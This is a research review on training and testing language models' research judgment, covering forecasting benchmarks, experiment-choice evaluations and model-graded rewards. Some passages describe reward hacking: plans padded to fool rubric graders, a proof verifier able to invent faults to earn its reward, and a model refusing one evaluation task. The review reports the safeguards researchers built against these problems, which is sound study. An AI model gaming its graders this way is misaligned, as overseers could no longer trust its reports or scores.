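*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) took a similar approach with much smaller models. Its dataset contains 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The starting figure is again below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the gain came from learning to ignore the order of the methods. The trained model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest scores and about 85% of the rest.

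When Mule and colleagues tested the models on other subjects, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, most of this advantage disappeared. The trained model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. The main test used new methods but many of the same leaderboards as the training data, so the model may have learned what tends to win on a particular benchmark. Such knowledge is more useful to a researcher who works on that benchmark than to one entering a new field.

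Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own reasoning for the training pairs, kept only the arguments that reached the right answer, and trained on those. Accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% from training on the answers alone. They suspect that the arguments were often unsound. A model that is close to guessing will often reach the right answer for a bad reason, and checking only the answer doesn't filter out those cases.

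Gong and colleagues saw the same pattern in management, where a model trained to reason before answering scored 40.3%, below the 59.2% from direct training. In Mule and colleagues' experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first did slightly worse on familiar leaderboards but slightly better on other subjects, reaching 49%. The best of them also scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test questions, compared with 63.4% for direct training. But its explanations got worse as training went on. It sometimes wrote that a method was better because it was newer, although the descriptions gave no dates.

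None of these tests used the kind of step-by-step explanations that developers buy from experts. They show that a model can learn from labels alone to predict results, without anyone putting the underlying knowledge into words.

### Fashion and slow recognition

Citations partly reflect a topic's popularity, so a weak paper on a popular topic can get more than a strong paper on a less popular one. Tong and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the papers in each pair by subfield and date, then ran two stricter tests. One used 541 pairs of papers that were linked to the same computer science professor and came out in the same quarter. The other used 245 pairs whose text an automatic measure rated as similar. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

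These controls make it unlikely that the model learned only to recognise famous authors or popular subjects. They can't rule out fashions within a subject, such as a technique that is popular that year. They also don't show that citations measure quality. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no relationship between review scores and later citations among accepted papers, so a model that predicts citations well may be learning something different from what reviewers look for.

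The controls don't address a separate problem, slow recognition. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected lifetime citations, but their labels count only the citations it has so far. Their test papers from 2025 had at most about 18 months to collect any. Kale and colleagues use citations per year, which doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a paper gets no citations for nine years and 100 in its tenth. Its average of 10 a year puts it in the middle of their five levels, but a year earlier it would have been in the lowest.

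A developer could train only on papers at least 20 years old, but the model might then learn outdated standards. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on papers from 2025 or later, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers put about 50% too many papers in the top tier, probably because competition for the best journals had increased.

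Outcome labels are available as soon as the experiment ends, so slow recognition doesn't affect them. But they measure only success on the benchmarks researchers chose. They can show that one method beats another at translation, but not whether translation was worth working on.

### Missing failures

Researchers rarely publish a method that fails to beat what already exists, so the losing methods in conference papers are mostly older ones that worked well enough to be published earlier. Comparisons drawn from these papers therefore include many good methods that lost to better ones, but few plausible ideas that didn't work. A model trained on them could also learn that the newer method usually wins, because authors tend to publish when it does. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy did not depend much on which method was newer, but nearly all of Mule and colleagues' trained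 models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs.

The best test of a model's judgment uses ideas that researchers carried out regardless of how promising the results looked. Wen and colleagues took 33 unpublished projects of this kind from the second Stanford experiment and asked their system whether each new idea had beaten the simpler method it was compared with. It was right on 21, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, since about half the ideas came from AI and none had appeared online. But guessing would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time, and if most of the ideas failed, always predicting failure might have done as well.

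A company that keeps its own records can use its failed experiments as well as published successes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, including changes that made results worse. They put these records in Claude Opus 5's prompt, without further training, and asked it to predict the effects of changes it had not seen. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and 0 when it is unrelated to the real one. Records from the same experimental set-up raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

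Records from other set-ups helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of tests. They can also mislead. Variants of a training algorithm called Muon had improved results in most of the other set-ups, so a simple statistical method predicted that one such variant would help a small model called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude Opus 5 had predicted a decline of almost exactly this size without seeing any records.

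In one set-up, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models. The weakest model with records ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them. Giving a model more time to reason made much less difference than giving it records. This suggests that access to past results, including failures, can matter more than a model's general ability.

The experiments behind these records used 171,862 GPU hours, or about 65 each, even though most involved small models. But a large AI company produces records like these in its normal work, so the lack of published failures is a much smaller problem for it than for academics and small developers.

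### Does this training teach conformity?

A model rewarded for predicting what other researchers will cite may learn to avoid ideas that most of them would reject. Comparing papers in pairs makes this worse. Suppose that a conventional follow-up study reliably gets 40 citations, while an unusual idea has a 5% chance of getting 1,000 and otherwise gets 2. The unusual idea would average about 52 citations, so it has more expected impact. But it loses 95% of the comparisons, so a model trained on them will learn to prefer the conventional study. A company that can try hundreds of ideas would often want the opposite preference, since one large success can make up for many failures.

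The top of Kale and colleagues' five levels has a similar effect, because a paper with 40 citations a year counts the same as one with 4,000. Labels that record only which method won also omit how much it won by. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the model predict how much each change will help, but they ask for the median result, which would still not reflect a 5% chance of a breakthrough.

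The controls for author, topic and date can't detect this bias, because the label itself favours the safer idea. Testing on later papers doesn't help if they reflect the same preferences. Jiang acknowledges a similar problem with scoring ideas by their resemblance to published work, since an idea that opens a new direction may not resemble any of it. A better test would mix ideas that most experts rejected at the time but that later proved right with rejected ideas that really were bad, because a judge that had learned only to agree with most experts would reject them all.

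Researchers also disagree about what good work looks like, and averaging their judgments hides this. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals. The researchers sometimes disagreed about the same pair, for instance when one proposal was more original and the other more widely applicable. To estimate what researchers in general would prefer, Fan and colleagues first trained a system on evidence that emerged after the proposals, such as how the research turned out. They then adjusted it to each person using only 15 comparisons.

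A developer could use the same approach to combine inexpensive records with a small amount of expert judgment. Someone with an unusually good track record of backing unpopular ideas that later worked could make 15 comparisons in a little over two hours, at nine minutes each. The adjusted system would predict what that person likes, but somebody would still have to try the ideas it chose to find out whether it had also learned to recognise what works.

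## Do AI agents choose experiments as well as expert researchers?

Besides predicting which of two finished methods won, a researcher has to choose an experiment, wait for the result, interpret it and then choose the next one. TasteVal, published in October 2026, compares AI models with human experts on this process. On average, the best model reached the experts' results in less than half the computing time.

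### Separating judgment from coding

An agent that gets a poor result may have chosen a poor experiment or written bad code. Jaffe and Sherburn separate these causes by dividing the work. The researcher, either the model under test or a human expert, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether the researcher is a person or a model. It may not suggest experiments or interpret results. If a description leaves out something important, the coder marks the experiment as failed instead of supplying the missing detail.

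On the sample task with nine languages, the researcher might start by asking for equal shares of each language, with the scarce Zulu text repeated. The coder trains the small model on this mixture and reports its error in each language. If the error is much higher in Zulu than in the other languages, the researcher might then ask for fewer repetitions or cleaner text.

The real test has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch and keep unpublished so that models can't look up or memorise solutions. The tasks include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Each researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful GPU, and must finish within 120 hours. Researchers see a score after each experiment, but their final result comes from separate data they never see.

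The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. On average, three experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task. Comparing the average of those six with the experts' best attempt favours the experts. Even so, the best of three attempts may fall well short of what the strongest specialist in the field could do.

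### Measuring taste in GPU hours

Jaffe and Sherburn express experimental taste as a compute multiplier, which is the computation an expert needs to reach a result divided by what the model needs to reach the same result:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{H_{\text{expert}}(s)}{H_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

H(s) is the number of GPU hours a run takes to reach score s. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so s is the final score of the worse run, and all 40 of that run's hours count toward its H(s).

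Suppose the expert finishes the language task after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 and 0.5 on two tasks average to 2.

A second measure compares final scores regardless of time, on a scale where a deliberately naive submission gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

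| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
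| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for all models gives almost the same figure, 2.25.

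The difference in cost is much larger. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time and the coder's fees, while an expert run cost $9,123 on average, including a salary of $119 an hour. For the price of one expert run, a developer could buy about 32 model runs and keep the best.

### Two measures, two rates of progress

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in any single model's multiplier, and leaving out the two newest models barely changes the trend. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of speeding up.

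From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by 63%. The multiplier can grow much faster than the score because runs tend to improve slowly towards the end. Only 43% of Fable 5.1's runs, and 21% of GPT-5's, improved at all after the first 30 hours. If an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1 after 40, raising a model's final score from 0.9 to 1, an 11% improvement, doubles its multiplier from 0.5 to 1.

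Reaching the same result in half the time is very useful to a developer who is short of GPU time. A developer who wants results that no expert could reach will care more about the final scores, where the four leading models are 9 to 14% ahead. Neither figure directly measures what would happen at a large company, because each researcher in TasteVal runs one experiment at a time on one GPU, while companies run many at once on far more GPUs.

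### What the models did differently

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied from run to run, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Experts usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per run. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, often bundling several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

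The models did well despite habits that a supervisor would probably correct. Those habits may have done little harm because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks' scoring to be quick and to have little random variation. In a field with noisier results, a researcher who doesn't check for chance variation would follow more false leads.

The experts also had to learn how to instruct the coder. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions in an average expert run, mostly for leaving out details, but only 0.5 in an average run by Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not take them as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back. Still, some of the models' lead may come from skill at briefing another model rather than research taste. Dividing the work does not seem to have made much difference to the models themselves. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 with a separate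 coder and 0.80 when it also wrote the code.

Reasoning for longer improved the models' choices. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at a low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. In one variant, it had to keep thinking until the running experiment finished or it had written 200,000 tokens. It then often made numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its multiplier was an estimated 38% higher than at the maximum setting, although the uncertainty interval includes zero gain. If the gain is real, developers can partly make up for scarce GPU time by paying for more reasoning.

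### No inventions, from models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had found anything new. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. On the language task, trying several settings of a standard rule for balancing languages would probably count as "tuned". Combining a published quality filter with a published balancing rule would be "composed", and changing how the filter works would be "modified". An "invented" submission needs at least one main component that is not in the literature.

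None of the 540 submissions was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. In runs with multipliers of 0.5 or more, most submissions were composed.

This doesn't set the models apart from the experts, whose submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. These labels come from a model. Neither the experts nor the models invented anything in 40 GPU hours. The result mainly shows that a researcher can win at these tasks by combining known methods well. It doesn't show how models would compare with experts on a problem that known methods cannot solve.

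### Predicting results in advance

An agent that can run 24 experiments in 40 GPU hours wastes less than two GPU hours, on average, on a bad choice. It can therefore do well without knowing in advance which ideas will work. This foresight matters much more when a single experiment requires training a large new model.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026) directly tested how well models predict experiment results, using eight small tasks from past data-science competitions. Three models proposed changes to a working program, half intended to improve its score and half to worsen it. The changes intended to worsen the score had to be ones that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. The same models then implemented the changes, which gave 269 usable results. Five models predicted the new score from the program, its current score and the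 proposed change.

Opus 5.5 predicted best, with an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real changes shared about half their variance. Fable 5.1 followed at 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.38, while the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.18 and 0.13. Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt.

If predictions and results follow a bell curve, picking the idea with the highest prediction captures, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea. That is 70% for Opus 5.5, which has an R² of 0.49, and 36% for Kimi K3.

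Some of Opus 5.5's predictions were very good. In a task about predicting whether a request for free pizza will succeed, one proposal was to add a column showing whether the giver's name is known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, presumably because a request with a known giver has already succeeded, and the actual improvement was 2.75. In a task about recognising dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small) as a change that should lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

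All five models underestimated large effects. When a change really improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. This sounds like excessive caution, but a forecaster who cannot tell which ideas will have large effects should make moderate predictions. For predictions that are right on average, the slope equals R², which would be 0.49 here. Reading the relationship the other way gives

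$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

For each extra standard deviation of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the real change was only about 0.8 standard deviations larger. Its predictions were slightly too extreme, so scaling them up would make them less accurate. It missed large effects because it failed to predict where they would occur.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. The study ran each idea only once, so random variation in training may account for some of the errors, and nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would have done. The study also included no human experts, and all the tasks were much smaller than training a language model.

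Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar limit when they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the earlier results from the same run. As a baseline, they guessed that the score would stay the same, and they estimated how much error was unavoidable because of random variation. The best models' error was about halfway between the baseline's error and the unavoidable error.

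### Do agents know which of their own ideas are best?

Researchers usually have to choose among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven papers on language processing, all so recent that little follow-up work existed. Each model read a paper and proposed five small experiments inspired by it, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. The model set a threshold for each experiment in advance, such as an improvement of at least five percentage points, then estimated the chance of passing it and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A different agent implemented every experiment, regardless of rank, with up to 45 minutes on one machine.

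The agents proposed 415 experiments, and 412 produced a result. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment matched its description, whether the evidence was valid and how valuable it was. Two other AI judges searched for similar earlier work.

By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. The agents often had the same obvious idea. One paper included a mathematical argument that its method for generating text faster was correct. The four larger models wrote eight sets of proposals for that paper, and all eight began with the same check of that argument.

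Agents were less impressive at ranking experiments than at proposing them. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The ranking's advantage was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents ranked that experiment first 47% of the time. On average, their top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

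Kanke then tested whether the agents had learned anything useful from their own reading and searching. A fresh copy of the same model saw only the original paper and the five finished proposals, and made its own predictions. Kanke scored both sets of predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, clearly better than the 0.240 from predicting the average pass rate on the other papers, but not measurably better than the fresh copies. Perhaps the written proposals already contained everything useful, since each had to be complete enough for a stranger to carry out.

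An experiment can miss its pass threshold and still support the idea it tested. Four sets of proposals tested whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, and AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three of the experiments had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests and passed only 25% of them, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also proposed two-thirds of the experiments that were both non-obvious and went beyond the paper, so pass rate is a poor way for a developer to choose between models.

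The main weakness is the use of AI auditors. In a check on one paper, another model secretly added a defect to each of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the originals. But they agreed only moderately about research value, and poorly about whether an experiment matched its description. The two judges of novelty differed even more. One found close earlier work for 28 of the experiments and the other for 117, so the total of 194 depends heavily on the choice of judges.

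Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that proposed experiments. The auditors could see the experiments' results, which should make judging them easier than judging untested ideas. However, the auditors tended to prefer experiments that had passed their thresholds, and the agents tended to put experiments that were likely to pass at the top of their rankings. This shared preference might explain some of the agents' advantage over a random pick. The study has no human baseline, so researchers might be just as poor at ranking their own ideas.

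### A research question without a score

TasteVal's tasks define success in advance. To test how much this helps the models, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and all the scores on four of the tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see their own scores.

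In almost every run, the models built their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5 often looked for public data that fit its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Choosing a good substitute is a form of judgment that the ordinary version of TasteVal doesn't test.

Research for publication offers even less guidance, since a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU time and internet access. The agent wrote its own paper, and researchers who had written the original graded it as they would a conference submission.

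One question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data makes such a model less accurate, but not when the data changes without affecting accuracy. Within 14 hours, it rejected six approaches after small experiments on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left, but it didn't look for better approaches. It wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal workings offer no useful signal for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

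The other question was whether developers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one method after about five. David Africa, an author of the original paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The original authors gave the agents' two papers 1 and 2 out of 6, both clear rejections. The low scores were not due to coding problems. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty GPU set-ups, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts.

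The agents went wrong when they tested those ideas, running experiments too small to settle a question and then treating a negative result as final. A separate AI reviewer rejected their drafts in all fifteen rounds of revision, often for the same reasons as the human graders. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

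Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting.

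The study also had no human control. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, and a researcher with only six days might also have written a weak paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. The unspent budgets support this reply but don't prove it.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes. It did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its solution at scale. Newer models may do better. On TasteVal, the multiplier nearly tripled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5.

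### When someone else sets the goal

Opus 4.8 took both kinds of test. It matched the best experts on TasteVal, with a final score of 1.01, but its two papers for Kirgis and colleagues got the lowest and second-lowest grades available. The tests differ in too many ways to compare these results directly. For example, experts on TasteVal had the same 40 GPU hours as the model, whereas the NeurIPS authors had months.

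Still, the contrast fits a broader pattern in which agents match or beat experts when somebody else sets a measurable goal and results come back quickly. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, where agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program. An agent with a measurable goal needs only moderate foresight, because it can try many things and keep whatever scores best.

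The evidence is weaker when agents have to pick the question, both because they seem to do worse and because their choices are hard to grade. Hall and Myers showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder and asked them to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared more than 260 of the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, and leading models didn't win consistently until January 2026.

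The newest models mostly fell short in choosing questions, but the human graders did not agree consistently on this task, so the result is much less reliable than the result on designs. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person came up with it.

*IdeaTaste* compares proposals with what researchers did next instead of asking graders to judge them. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The proposals matched the broad directions those fields took in 2026 but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. Like Jiang's scoring, this method gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued. TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, relies on expert preferences instead, and even the best model fell well short of other researchers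 on it.

AI companies seem to have been cautious about letting agents make these choices. Kanke cites an early 2026 risk report on agents inside four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found no evidence that any of the four companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

Kanke proposes a more direct test. An agent would divide a fixed research budget among its own ideas, could change its plans after the first results, and would compete with human researchers who have the same budget. This would show whether agents spend their budget on the right questions, which neither TasteVal nor rTaste can show. But someone would still have to judge which findings were worth having. In rTaste, three language models did this.

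## Can strong models supply the feedback themselves?

If language models could judge which findings are worth having, developers could train on those judgments and buy far fewer from experts. Models already do much of the grading in other areas. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard to train on grades that a model assigns using a rubric when no program can check the answers. But a model's grades can depend on human judgment supplied earlier, such as a rubric's criteria, and can contain mistakes that the model in training will learn.

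### From written principles to self-grading

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model applied written principles to judge harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. By 2023, researchers were using strong models as general-purpose judges of chatbot answers. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early work found that these judges agreed well with people but had biases related to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it. With self-rewarding models, which followed in 2024, a single model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them, trained on its own preferences and repeated the cycle.

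*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces rubric training back to Constitutional AI, which used the same principles for every task, whereas developers now use a separate rubric for each prompt. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) reviews methods that need no written criteria and instead reward a model for being confident or for giving the answer that most of its own attempts give. Both rewards can reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

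*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious method, which searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. It starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, given all the other labels, and fixes contradictions, such as A beating B and B beating A. It mostly keeps changes that make the labels easier to predict from one another.

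The researchers used this method on 5,000 pairs of answers to train a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Claude reward model produced the scores, so the comparison also relies on an AI judge.

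The method can only bring out a concept that the model has already learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed a test to make it fail, in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than guessing. Research taste might be a more familiar concept, since models are trained on many arguments about what makes research good. The low scores on TASTE don't rule this out, because a model's direct answers may not reflect everything it has learned. On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, models whose direct answers were often close to chance did about as well with this method as with correct labels. But none of these experiments involved research ideas.

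### Rubrics taken from papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to grade research plans against criteria from published papers. One model reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each insight, it writes a research goal, a reference plan and 15 requirements for a good plan. A second model cuts the requirements to ten and keeps the best set from each paper.

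One goal was to find a way to automatically rewrite software documentation so that language models could use it more easily. Some of the ten requirements, such as avoiding manual work, repeated parts of the goal. Others, such as having the model learn about the software by trial and error, were not in it.

The model in training sees only the goal and writes eight plans. A frozen copy of the original model grades them, with access to the requirements and the reference plan. For each requirement, it lists any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan breaks, such as being specific or having no overlooked flaws. A requirement counts as met only if that list is empty. The reward is

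$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{total requirements}} - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of the ten requirements earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. In early trials without the limit, plans became much longer, since a longer plan covers more requirements by chance and model graders tend to give long answers higher scores.

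The grader is no more capable than the original plan writer, but it has access to what the paper's researchers worked out. This creates a generation–verification gap without requiring a stronger model.

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison and 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The trained model's plans scored 7.9 out of ten on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also reports that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok 4 Thinking, a much larger model, on 59.6% of goals.

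The experts expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results 73% of the time, but judged it more feasible only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, and given the Stanford experiments, the low feasibility score is a reason for caution.

The experts were unanimous on 33 goals, choosing the trained model on 31 and the original on two. If three experts each preferred the trained model 70% of the time, regardless of the goal, they would be unanimous on about 37 goals, 34 for the trained model and three for the original. So the study is good evidence that training improved the plans on average, but it shows little sign that the experts could agree on which goals the training had helped with.

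No expert labelled any plans for training. The human input came mainly from the researchers who wrote the papers. Experts later rated 84% of the extracted requirements as at least necessary for a good plan. A developer can't extract a rubric this way for an unanswered question, but what the model learns may still carry over, since AI graders scored a model trained only on medical goals 15% higher than the original model on machine-learning goals.

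### Training a model to check proofs

A model can also learn to find faults without a reference answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which proof-checking programs can't read.

They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Shao and colleagues then trained a verifier to describe each proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert's score is s and the prediction is s′, the reward is

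$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier that predicts 0.5 for a proof the expert scored 0 therefore receives a reward of 0.5. But a verifier could also get the full reward by predicting the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. To prevent this, experts scored some of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second checker that assesses whether the reported faults are real. They included this checker's assessment in the verifier's reward.

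Next, they trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. About a quarter of its reward depended on assessing its own proof accurately. Without this training, a model that wrote and graded a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and had the second checker test every fault the verifier reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

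In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. Experts still scored the first proofs and the first analyses, labelled proofs with AI help in earlier rounds, and assessed the final results. The main text doesn't give the number of expert labels, so it is hard to say how small the human contribution was.

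The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human scored 90. For the hardest problems, it kept revising until a proof passed 64 checks or it ran out of rounds. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a particular error, the error would survive all 64 only 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier could not detect that kind of error, the error would survive every check.

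This approach could probably help with experimental design, because a missing comparison is a specific fault that a second checker can confirm. It seems less promising for choosing problems. When the TASTE researchers disagreed about how to weigh novelty against feasibility, neither side had made a mistake that a checker could identify.

### Judging with hindsight

A judge that knows how a project turned out has another kind of advantage. Anthropic used such a judge on research sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, the company identified a moment when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher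 had proposed the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Every model faced the same moments, so this is reasonable evidence of improvement, though the difference is only about 17 moments.

The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good next step 80% of the time, independently of each other. The model will then have the better step in about 80% of the cases where the researcher chose badly, even though the two are equally good overall. In the remaining cases, where the researcher chose well, the model can at best match them.

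Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment were either a detour or a strong move, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, more than two-thirds of moments would have to be detours for the judge to prefer its suggestions most of the time. Most researchers probably take detours less often than that.

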